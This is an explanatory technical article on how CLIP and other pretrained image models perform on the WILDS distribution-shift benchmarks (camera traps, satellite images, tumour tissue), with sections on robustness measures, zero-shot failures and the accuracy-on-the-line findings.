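# How large pretrained models perform on in-the-wild distribution shift benchmarks

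## The benchmarks, the models and how robustness is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data people train a machine learning model on and the data they later use it on. An image classifier trained on images from one group of hospitals, one set of cameras or one decade of satellite pictures usually makes more mistakes on images from another, even though the task is nominally the same. Benchmarks of "in-the-wild" shift measure this drop in accuracy on real data, not on photographs that a researcher has deliberately blurred or recoloured. Large pretrained models are an obvious candidate for reducing the drop. Their developers train them on very large, general collections, such as captioned images from the web, before anyone chooses a particular task.

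Wildlife monitoring is a well-documented case. Ecologists leave heat- or motion-triggered cameras ("camera traps") in fixed places to photograph whatever passes. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on photographs from ten camera traps in the American Southwest. They then tested it on photographs taken by the same cameras on other days, and on photographs from nine new cameras in the same region. The 15 animal classes were the same, but the error rate was 19% on the old cameras and 41% on the new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal removed most of the background and lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate on the new cameras was still more than double. The mix of species was similar in the two groups of cameras, so Beery and colleagues doubted that it explained the gap. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of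 night-time camera-trap pictures from Japanese farmland, still describes the drop in performance at unseen locations as a central challenge of the field.

Test data is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same sources as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from other sources, such as new cameras. For a pretrained model, both terms are defined relative to the training set for the task, not the pretraining data.

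### WILDS and three of its tasks

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets with shifts of this kind, covering photographs, microscope slides, molecules, text and code. Each example is labelled with its domain, such as the camera, hospital, region or user it came from. In some datasets, none of the test domains appear in the training set. In others, the same domains appear in both but in different proportions, and the score is the model's performance on the group where it does worst. Some datasets combine both kinds of shift. WILDS specifies which examples to use for training, validation and testing, and its software computes the official scores. The validation set used to choose settings is also OOD. For camera traps, it comes from a third group of cameras.

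Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if ordinary models did clearly worse under the shift, and they left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop. WILDS is therefore useful for testing remedies, but it is a poor guide to how often shifts lower performance in general.

Three of its image tasks recur in work on pretrained models.

The task in **iWildCam** is to identify the animal species in a camera-trap photograph. The dataset has 182 classes, including "empty", and 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries. The training set has 129,809 images from 243 cameras, and the OOD test set has 42,791 images from 48 other cameras. The ID test set has 8,154 images taken by the training cameras on different days. Illumination, angle, vegetation and the local mix of animals vary between cameras.

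The official measure is macro F1. For each class $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of images labelled $c$ by the model that really show $c$, and recall $R_c$ is the share of images of $c$ that the model labels correctly. The score averages their harmonic mean over the $C$ classes present in the test set:

$$\text{macro F1}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

A rare species is therefore deliberately given the same weight as a common one, because endangered animals are rare and are often the ones ecologists most need to count.

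In **FMoW** (Functional Map of the World), models classify what a building or piece of land in a satellite image is used for, with 62 categories such as shopping mall or road bridge. The labelled part of the WILDS version has 141,696 images. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) reports this number correctly, but the overview in the original WILDS paper lists 523,846, the size of the larger collection the images come from. Training images date from 2002 to 2013 and OOD test images from 2016 to 2018. All five world regions appear in both periods, though Africa and Oceania have far fewer images than the rest. The main measure is worst-region accuracy, the accuracy in the region where the model does worst.

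In **Camelyon17**, a model predicts whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The 455,954 patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training set (302,436 patches), a fourth the validation set and a fifth the OOD test set (85,054 patches). Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked most different from the others. Much of the variation between hospitals comes from how laboratories stain the tissue. Half the patches in every split show tumour, so accuracy is a fair measure and guessing scores 50%.

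Koh and colleagues obtained the results in the table with ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training set, without any added method for handling the shift.

| Task | Official measure | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | 58.3 or 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |

Only the Camelyon17 baseline network was trained from scratch. The iWildCam and FMoW networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A large pretrained model that scores above 31.0 on iWildCam is therefore outperforming a smaller pretrained model.

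FMoW has two ID figures because ID performance can sensibly be defined in two ways. The first, 58.3, comes from testing the model on held-out images from its own training period, before 2013. Comparing it with performance on later images confounds the shift with difficulty, since the later images might be harder to classify. For the second, 48.6, Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with later ones, kept the total constant, and tested on the same late images that gave 32.3. The gap is 26.0 points by the first method and 16.3 by the second. The smaller gap isolates the effect of the shift better, though it may slightly understate it, because a model trained on both periods can do worse on the later one than a model trained only on that period.

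The FMoW drop is also uneven across regions. Accuracy falls in all five, but it falls most in Africa, from 69.1% on images from before 2013, among the highest of the regions, to 32.3% on later images. Accuracy in the other four regions is between 55% and 59% on the later images, so the worst-region score is in effect the accuracy in Africa.

Results on Camelyon17 are noisy. Across ten training runs that differed only in the random seed, accuracy on the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and WILDS's *get started* page advises against developing methods on this dataset alone for that reason. A five-point gain in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a method is better. The drop in accuracy on the test hospital is still real. When Koh and colleagues moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the remaining nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%,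 so the low accuracy was not just due to the patches being hard to classify.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training algorithms designed for shifts between domains or groups. None clearly improved on ordinary training for these three tasks; the best result was 32.8 on iWildCam, against 31.0 for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues then added millions of unlabelled images and text samples to WILDS without changing the labelled data or the measures. They found clear gains from the extra data only on Camelyon17 and FMoW, so there was still plenty of room for improvement through other approaches, including pretraining at much larger scale.

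### Scores that do not compare

Published results on these datasets use different measures, and the choice of measure matters more than most differences between models. On photographs from new cameras, the ordinary iWildCam model has a macro F1 of 31.0 but an accuracy of 71.6%. Between old cameras and new ones, its macro F1 falls by 16 points and its accuracy by only 4. On FMoW, the model with a worst-region accuracy of 32.3% has an average accuracy of 53.0%.

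An extreme case shows why accuracy and macro F1 differ so much on iWildCam. About 34% of the images are empty, so a classifier that always answered "empty" would reach 34% accuracy on a test set with that mix. Its F1 score would be 51% for the empty class and zero for every animal class, an average of 0.3% over the 182 classes.

Macro F1 and accuracy do not always move together. Koh and colleagues' model has a higher macro F1 on the OOD validation cameras than on the OOD test cameras (37.4 against 31.0) but a lower accuracy (62.7% against 71.6%), because the two groups of cameras differ in which species they photographed and how often their images were empty. The same thing happens when a paper evaluates on a subset, for instance without the empty images or with only the more common species. So if one paper reports a score of 50 on "iWildCam" and another reports 35, the model with the higher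 score may not be the better one. It is safe to compare scores within one paper, or between papers that use the official split and measure.

### CLIP: matching images with texts

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Other groups have since trained models in the same way on other datasets, and these are also called CLIP models.

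CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Both vectors are scaled to length 1, so that their dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ image-text pairs (32,768 for the original CLIP). Call the image vectors $u_1,\dots,u_N$ and the text vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ belong together. The contrastive loss is

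$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the true text for image $i$ among all the texts in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the true image for text $i$ among all the images. Lowering $L$ pulls the vectors of real pairs together and pushes those of the $N^2-N$ wrong pairs apart. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in cosine affect the probabilities, and training adjusts it along with the network weights.

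Nothing in this procedure involves a fixed list of categories, and that makes zero-shot classification possible, meaning classification with no training on the task. The user writes a short description of each class, the text encoder turns the descriptions into vectors, and the prediction is the class whose vector has the highest cosine with the image vector. Suppose a camera-trap photograph has these cosines with three descriptions, and $\tau$ is 0.01 (the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed):

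| Description | Cosine | Cosine / τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of an ocelot" | 0.27 | 27 | 88% |
| "a photo of a gray fox" | 0.25 | 25 | 12% |
| "a photo of an impala" | 0.22 | 22 | 1% |

The probabilities come from raising $e$ to each number in the third column and dividing by the sum of the results. They add up to 101 here only because of rounding. The prediction is "ocelot". With $\tau$ at 0.07, its value at the start of training, the same cosines would give "ocelot" only 45%, but it would still rank first because temperature changes the confidence and not the ranking.

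The wording of the descriptions affects the ranking. A bare class name can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" is both a bird and a machine), and the texts in CLIP's training data were rarely single words. Radford and colleagues therefore used templates such as "a photo of a {label}", or "a satellite photo of a {label}" for satellite images, and often averaged the text vectors from many templates. Together, the templates and the averaging added almost 5 points of accuracy on ImageNet. Two papers that word the descriptions differently can therefore report different zero-shot scores for the same CLIP weights on the same images.

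There are two basic ways to adapt such a model with labelled examples. A linear probe keeps the pretrained network frozen and trains only a linear classifier on the feature vectors it computes for the training images. Full fine-tuning trains the classifier and all the network's weights on the task. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy, but Radford and colleagues preferred the probe for judging pretraining because fine-tuning can change the features and so hide their weaknesses. CLIP's zero-shot classifier is also a linear classifier on the image vector, but it uses the text vectors as its weights instead of learning them from labelled examples.

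ID and OOD scores mean something slightly different for a zero-shot model, which has not been trained on images from either the old or the new cameras. A gap between its two scores points to differences between the test sets (in difficulty, class mix or perhaps resemblance to the pretraining data) and cannot come from overfitting to the old cameras.

### Effective robustness

Adaptation makes it necessary to separate two things that a single OOD score mixes up. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to CLIP on ImageNet, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, while its average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Did the model get better or less robust? Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed a way to put the question. They compare a model's OOD accuracy with what its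 ID accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the effective robustness of model $f$, and $\beta$ is a baseline curve fitted to many ordinary models. On several shifts, these models fall close to a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on a logit scale, $\text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the regions near 0 and 1.

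Taori and colleagues illustrate the need for this with two hypothetical models. Model A has 80% ID accuracy and 75% OOD accuracy; model B has 90% and 76%. B leads by 10 points on the ID data but by only 1 point on the OOD data. Suppose the baseline for ordinary models is $\text{logit}(\beta(x))=\text{logit}(x)-1$, which predicts 59.5% OOD accuracy for a model with A's ID accuracy and 76.8% for one with B's. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 59.5 = 15.5 points, and model B's is 76 − 76.8 = −0.8. B is still the better choice for use on the shifted data, but A is the better one to study when looking for a method that resists shift.

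A high effective robustness $\rho$ can mislead on its own, because a change to a model that lowers both its ID and OOD accuracy may still lift it above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the difference in OOD accuracy with and without the change. The two measures can disagree badly, as they did on one test of small changes between video frames. Models trained to withstand deliberate pixel-level tampering had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their OOD accuracy was, on average, higher than their ID accuracy predicted but lower than that of the models they were meant to improve on.

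Measuring effective robustness also requires a linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy to use as a baseline. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found such a trend for FMoW and iWildCam but not for Camelyon17.

How robust a large pretrained model looks can depend on which test set is used as the ID test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned photographs. The OOD test set was ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set. When the ID test set was ImageNet, the YFCC models mostly lay above the line of the ImageNet models and looked more robust. When it was drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models looked more robust. Each group looked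 more robust when the ID test set came from data it had not trained on, because its lower ID score reduced the OOD score expected of it.

Shi and colleagues address this by predicting OOD accuracy from two ID test sets at once, one for each training collection, so the baseline becomes a plane instead of a line. In a similar comparison on small images, the average effective robustness of ImageNet models on the CIFAR-10.2 test set fell from 3.9 points to 0.6 under this method. WILDS offers only the task's own ID test set, so a zero-shot CLIP model may sit well above the line on iWildCam partly because it scores modestly on the ID test set, whose cameras it never trained on.

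## CLIP without task training on camera-trap, satellite and microscope images

Zero-shot CLIP does much worse on WILDS tasks than on ImageNet and the test sets derived from it, such as sketches and sculptures of the same objects. CLIP's reputation for robustness comes mostly from ImageNet and these derived sets. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports a zero-shot accuracy of 76.6% on ImageNet and an average of 73.4% on five derived sets. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) still uses these sets to evaluate a new fine-tuning method.

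### Scores on iWildCam and FMoW

| Task | Measure | CLIP model | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | ViT-L/14@336px | 15.1 | 15.5 |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | ViT-B/32 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| FMoW | Accuracy (ID), worst-region accuracy (OOD) | ViT-L/14@336px | 28.0 | 23.8 |
| FMoW | Accuracy | ViT-B/32 | 16.3 | 17.8 |

Wortsman and colleagues reported the scores for ViT-L/14@336px, the CLIP model that performed best for Radford and colleagues. Its name describes its image encoder, a large vision transformer that takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into squares of 14 by 14. The other scores come from Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues (2023), who tested a smaller encoder in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization*. That encoder takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts them into squares of 32 by 32.

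Both models beat random guessing, which would give a macro F1 of about 0.5 on iWildCam and an accuracy of 1.6% on FMoW. But they score far below a model trained on the task. The ordinary network that Koh and colleagues trained for WILDS has a macro F1 of 31.0 on new cameras, twice that of the larger CLIP model. Its worst-region accuracy on later satellite images is 32.3%, compared with 23.8% for CLIP.

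The trained network's macro F1 drops by 16 points between old and new cameras, while zero-shot CLIP's does not drop. A classifier that guessed at random would also have no gap, so this alone does not show that CLIP is robust. An ecologist with new cameras would still be better off with the trained network.

On FMoW, the larger model's apparent 4.2-point loss compares accuracy over all regions on one test set with accuracy in the worst region on the other. Worst-region accuracy can't be higher than overall accuracy, so some drop would be likely even without any shift. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues used plain accuracy on both test sets, and their model did slightly better on the later images.

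### Land cover and tumour tissue

Radford and colleagues' own tests of CLIP included datasets similar to FMoW and Camelyon17. Like FMoW, EuroSAT and RESISC45 contain satellite images, with 10 and 45 classes respectively. PatchCamelyon has the same task as Camelyon17, and random guessing again scores 50%. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for five of their CLIP models.

| Image encoder | ImageNet (%) | EuroSAT (%) | RESISC45 (%) | PatchCamelyon (%) |
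|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 62.2 | 33.1 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ResNet-50x4 | 65.8 | 35.0 | 59.2 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-50x16 | 70.5 | 40.3 | 64.4 | 62.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.6 | 54.1 | 65.5 | 48.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3 | 59.9 | 71.6 | 58.8 |

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy of 59.9% on EuroSAT's ten classes is low, since the task is easy for a model with any training on it. A linear probe on the features of a ResNet trained only on ImageNet scored 97.1%. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's own features with one labelled example per class beat the zero-shot classifier. Radford and colleagues also point out that non-experts can classify satellite images reliably.

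*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* is more cautious about tumour detection, and doubts that a zero-shot test is meaningful for a task almost no one could do without instruction. The scores support this doubt. With 32,768 test patches, sampling error is only about 0.3 points, so ViT-B/16 is reliably below chance, while a ResNet with similar ImageNet accuracy is 12.5 points above it. Each model's text vectors probably happen to align with some visible property of the tissue that correlates positively with tumour in one case and negatively in another. A linear probe on the ImageNet ResNet scored 83.3% on the same task.

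*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) tests CLIP models on Camelyon17. It describes a competition in which entrants choose the image-text data for training a CLIP model while the training recipe stays fixed. The organizers test every model zero-shot on 38 tasks, including iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17, which are scored with the official WILDS measures on the OOD test images. On five of the 38 tasks, including Camelyon17 and PatchCamelyon, every model they evaluated scored close to random guessing, and the way they had filtered the training data made no consistent difference. On Camelyon17, that is roughly 50% accuracy, compared with about 70% for models trained on the task in the ordinary way.

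### Did gains on ImageNet carry over?

Among OpenAI's CLIP models, the larger model with higher ImageNet accuracy also does better on camera-trap and satellite images. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14@336px, ImageNet accuracy rises from about 63% to 76%, and macro F1 on new cameras in iWildCam rises from 6.6 to 15.5. Different research groups measured the two iWildCam scores and may have worded the class descriptions differently, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. On FMoW, the larger model's worst-region accuracy is 23.8%, so its accuracy over all regions is at least 6 points above the smaller model's 17.8%.

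Across model families, however, a model with higher ImageNet accuracy can do worse on satellite and microscope images. In the table above, ResNet-50x16 beats ViT-B/16 by 2 points on ImageNet but trails it by 14 on EuroSAT. BASIC-L, a larger model trained in much the same way as CLIP, has a zero-shot accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet, 9 points above the best CLIP model. Yet its developers, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021), list EuroSAT and PatchCamelyon among the tests on which it does worse than CLIP in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*. They conclude that such models are not ready for tasks that require medical or other specialist knowledge.

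Better training data helps on average. A ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp-1B, the 1.4 billion image-text pairs that Gadre and colleagues selected, scores 69.2% on ImageNet and averages 57.9% over the 38 tasks, against 63.3% and 52.5% for OpenAI's model of the same size. That average is weak evidence about the WILDS tasks, which are only three of the 38. It would have risen just as much if the three WILDS scores had not changed and the other 35 had gained 5.9 points on average. Gadre and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy tracks the overall average closely but not every individual task, and that the tasks with almost no correlation are often those where the models score near chance.

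How they selected the data may also matter. Their best filter at the largest scale applies two conditions. The first sorts images into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP vectors and keeps an image only if its cluster contains an ImageNet image. The second keeps only the 30% of pairs whose image and text OpenAI's CLIP rates as most similar. Both conditions seem likely to discard satellite and microscope pictures, because few of them resemble anything in ImageNet and CLIP is weak on such images. This is an inference from how the filter works, and confirming it would require comparing per-task scores with and without each condition.

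DataComp relies on zero-shot tests to compare models. To check that these tests rank models sensibly, Gadre and colleagues also trained linear probes on ImageNet and found that the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (rank correlations of 0.99 and 1.0). This agreement can't hold for tissue images if every zero-shot score is close to 50%, because the order of the models is then mostly accidental even when their features differ in quality.

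### Is the trouble in the images or in the words?

A zero-shot classifier can fail because the image encoder does not capture the relevant differences between images, or because the text vectors point in the wrong directions. Comparing it with a linear probe on the same encoder helps distinguish these causes, because the probe replaces only the text vectors.

Using CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, Vogt-Lowell and colleagues compared classification by text vectors with a classifier trained on the full training set. The trained classifier raised accuracy on later FMoW images from 17.8% to 40.4%, and macro F1 on images from new iWildCam cameras from 6.6 to 23.5. The encoder's features therefore contained a good deal of information that the class descriptions failed to pick out. Part of the gain came from the trained classifier also learning how common each class is, information that a zero-shot model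 lacks.

CLIP's features were better than those of an ordinary vision transformer of the same size, whose linear probes scored 31.8% and 19.7 on the same two test sets. But CLIP's features alone were not enough for camera traps. The larger CLIP model reached 39.9 on new cameras after Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights.

### Rare concepts in web data

The best-studied explanation for the weak link between words and images is that the training data contains too few examples of the relevant concepts. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, using CLIP models whose training data is public. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, mostly class names and nouns from captions. To count the training examples of each concept, they searched the captions for the words and ran an image-tagging model over the pictures. They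 counted an image-caption pair only if the concept appeared in both.

Zero-shot accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this count:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}(\text{number of matching pairs})$$

Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same $b$ points. If $b$ were 10, a class with 1,000 examples would need 9,000 more to gain 10 points and a further 90,000 to gain the next 10. The pattern held for training sets from 3 million to 400 million pairs. More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. Mostly the same concepts were rare in each dataset, so a different crawl of the web would not fix the shortage.

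One objection is that frequent concepts may do well only because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the relation with frequency remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts. (A later section deals with test images in pretraining data.)

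Neither experiment rules out that rare concepts are also harder. A wormsnake, one of the rarest concepts they found, is easier to confuse with other classes than a car is. Radford and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the training data while keeping the test fixed. They trained the same network on two equally large sets of image-text pairs, one from the photo-sharing collection YFCC and one from their own web data. Average zero-shot accuracy was nearly identical (29.6% for YFCC and 30.0% for the web data), but the YFCC model scored 19.9% on a bird dataset, where the other scored 4.5%. On car models, the YFCC model scored 3.8% and the other 10.9%. Radford and colleagues suspect that photographers upload many birds and flowers to YFCC, while the web data has more cars.

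Training data clearly matters for recognizing animals, but I think the rarity of concepts in that data only partly explains the WILDS scores. The evidence is indirect, because Udandarao and colleagues' test sets include EuroSAT but none of the WILDS tasks. They also built a test set, "Let It Wag!", from 130,000 ordinary web images of the 290 rarest concepts. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy was up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, and the gap was narrower for larger models. The best CLIP model's macro F1 on new cameras is about 60 points below its ImageNet accuracy. The two measures differ, but rare concepts in clear photographs seem to lower performance much less than camera-trap images do.

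### Viewpoint and image quality

Counting how often a concept occurs in the training data also misses how it appears in the images. EuroSAT's classes include forest, river and highway, which are common words in captions, but nearly all the matching photographs are taken from the ground. The training data has few images of rivers seen from orbit and captioned "river", and a count of rivers does not reveal that shortage. FMoW has the same problem with shopping malls and road bridges.

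The ImageNet ResNet that scored 97.1% on EuroSAT with a linear probe had also learned its features from ordinary photographs, so such features can distinguish land types seen from above. This suggests that CLIP has not learned to associate the overhead view with the name, at least for broad types of land.

With camera traps, the image itself is a bigger obstacle. Animals are often small, dark or partly out of frame. Beery and colleagues roughly halved their trained classifier's error rate on new cameras by cropping to the animal, but CLIP receives the whole scene at low resolution. ViT-B/32 divides the image into 49 squares and ViT-L/14@336px into 576, so an animal that fills 2% of the image covers about one square in the first model and about a dozen in the second. This may be one reason the larger model scores better, but the two encoders also differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate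 the effect of resolution.

### Class names that describe nothing visible

Zero-shot classification relies on class names that describe what is visible in the picture. The "empty" class name in iWildCam does not do this, because pictures without animals still show grass, trees or a road, and people rarely mention in captions what a photograph lacks.

The empty class counts for only 1/182 of the macro F1 if all classes are present, or about half a percentage point. But mistaking empty images for animals also lowers the F1 of the animal classes, which can reduce the macro F1 much more. Suppose that 34% of the 42,791 OOD test images are empty, as in the dataset overall, and that a model spreads them evenly over the 181 animal classes. Each class then receives about 80 false detections. For a species with 40 test images, all correctly recognized, precision would be 40/120, or 33%, and F1 would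 be 50% instead of 100%. Real errors would be less evenly spread, and their number can't be determined from the overall macro F1.

RxRx1, another WILDS dataset, is a more extreme case. Its images are microscope images of cells, and its 1,139 classes are the genetic treatments applied to them. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) notes that the shift comes from batch effects, which are differences between repeated runs of an experiment. A user could reword the camera-trap label "empty" as "a forest with no animals in it", but rewording would not help with RxRx1, because a treatment's name identifies what someone did to the cells and not how they look afterwards. A model could connect the two only if its training data paired many such images with the names of the treatments. RxRx1 is not among DataComp's 38 tasks, but a zero-shot model that has not learned this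 connection should score near the guessing rate of 0.09%.

Tumour tissue lies somewhere in between. The word "tumour" refers to something visible, but only a trained person can recognise it, and a model learns little about which cells to look for from a caption that just contains the word.

### Prompt wording

Some of the shortfall may come from poorly chosen descriptions. The templates and averaging that Radford and colleagues used on ImageNet also raised scores by almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets, about as much as using four times the computation. A gain of that size would not close the 37-point gap between zero-shot CLIP and the linear probe on EuroSAT, but individual datasets can be much more sensitive to the descriptions. Pham and colleagues attribute BASIC-L's failure on EuroSAT to the wording of its prompts and take this as a sign that such models do not really understand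 text.

Gadre and colleagues avoided tuning the prompt wording to individual models. For datasets that no one had tested zero-shot before, they reused templates from similar datasets. This makes the scores comparable between models, but they may understate how well a model could do with better prompts. Finding better prompts usually means trying several on labelled images from the task, so the result is no longer strictly zero-shot.

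## Three thousand models compared: does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

Zero-shot CLIP scores too low on the WILDS tasks to be much use, so people who need to classify such images generally train a model on labelled examples. They then have to choose among many candidate models, often with labelled test images only from the cameras, hospitals or years in the training data. Choosing the model with the best ID score makes sense only if ID scores predict OOD scores.

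Miller and colleagues compared the accuracy of about 3,000 models on familiar (ID) and new (OOD) data. They trained 1,895 models on CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes), 592 on FMoW, 461 on Camelyon17 and 197 on iWildCam. The models ranged from random forests working on raw pixels to large neural networks. The results were hard to predict from earlier theory, which limits the difference between a model's ID and OOD accuracy by a measure of how far apart the two kinds of data are. If they are far apart, almost any OOD accuracy is compatible with a given ID accuracy.

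### The probit scale

Each model is a point on a plot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. Miller and colleagues rescale both axes with the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below $z$. The probit transform converts an accuracy into the $z$ for which $\Phi(z)$ equals that accuracy.

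| Accuracy | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 0 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.33 |

The step from 90% to 99% is longer on this scale than the step from 50% to 80%. That seems right for accuracies, since going from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of a model's errors and going from 50% to 80% removes only three fifths. The probit scale does nearly the same job as the logit scale used for effective robustness, and both give straighter lines than plain percentages. A linear trend then means that

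$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+b$$

with the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$ for every model. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted this equation to neural networks from the same collection and got $a=0.952$ and $b=-0.163$ for FMoW. A network with 60% ID accuracy has a probit of 0.253, so the predicted OOD probit is 0.952 × 0.253 − 0.163 = 0.078, or 53% accuracy.

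### Where the line holds

| Task and models | Number of models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, starting from ImageNet weights | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores (on the probit scale) that the line accounts for. On FMoW it is close to 1 for both average and worst-region OOD accuracy. Changing the network, its settings, the length of training or the number of training images (from 1,000 to all 76,863) moves a model along the line. Training on more satellite images from the old years therefore improves accuracy on the new years, but only by as much as the line predicts from the gain in ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for FMoW and several other shifts, the line predicts the OOD accuracy of any ordinarily trained model to within one percentage point.

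The R² is high partly because the models vary widely in accuracy. The same scatter around the line would give a much lower R² among strong networks that differ by only a few points.

The fit on iWildCam is looser, partly because of measurement error. Many species have ten or fewer images in the test set, so a few lucky or unlucky predictions can noticeably shift the macro F1.

How the ID test set is built also affects how well ID scores predict OOD scores. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, and an earlier version of iWildCam split the images from the training cameras at random, so nearly identical pictures of the same animal could land in both the training set and the ID test set. Fine-tuned models on that version had similarly high ID scores but widely different OOD scores, which form a nearly vertical line when OOD is plotted against ID. The current version splits the images by date,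 which removes most of this overlap, though some near-duplicates remain, especially among pictures with no animal.

### Camelyon17 has no clear line

Among models with 95% ID accuracy on Camelyon17, OOD accuracy ranges from about 50%, which is chance, to about 95%. ID accuracy would therefore be of little use to a new hospital choosing among them.

Miller and colleagues tested whether noise between training runs explains the scatter in accuracy by training each model ten times with different random seeds and averaging the accuracies. The averages scattered about as much as the single runs, so differences between seeds are not enough to explain the scatter.

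| Training on Camelyon17 | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From ImageNet weights | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The random colour changes, which mimic differences in staining between hospitals, raised both OOD accuracy and R². But all the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so it is unclear whether less accurate models would follow the same line.

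When Miller and colleagues stopped training earlier, keeping the version of each from-scratch model that did best on ID validation images, the R² of the averages rose from 0.39 to 0.77. When they instead chose the version by its accuracy on images from a separate validation hospital, the R² was only 0.46. They have no explanation for this.

Another likely cause is the small number of slides. The OOD test patches come from only ten, and patches from the same slide share their tissue and staining, so a model that misreads one patch will probably misread many others from that slide. Miller and colleagues imitated this in a two-class task, airplanes against cats, by filling the test set with altered copies of a few photographs per class. The fit was poor with very few originals (R² of 0.66) and good with a hundred or more (0.94). Doing the same to the training set mattered much less, with an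 R² of 0.89 even at two originals per class. If Camelyon17 behaves similarly, its test set is effectively much smaller for ranking models than the number of patches suggests.

### What pretraining changes

On FMoW, networks that start from ImageNet weights do better on both old and new images than networks trained from scratch, but the same line relates accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data for both groups. The two groups follow different lines on iWildCam.

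Miller and colleagues suggest that this has to do with viewpoint. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, probably more than 243 fixed cameras do, so a network pretrained on it may be less sensitive to where a new camera is placed. Satellite images are all taken from above, so there is less to gain from this. Lighting, pose and background could matter in the same way. The experiment did not isolate these factors, so the explanation is still a guess, but a reasonable one.

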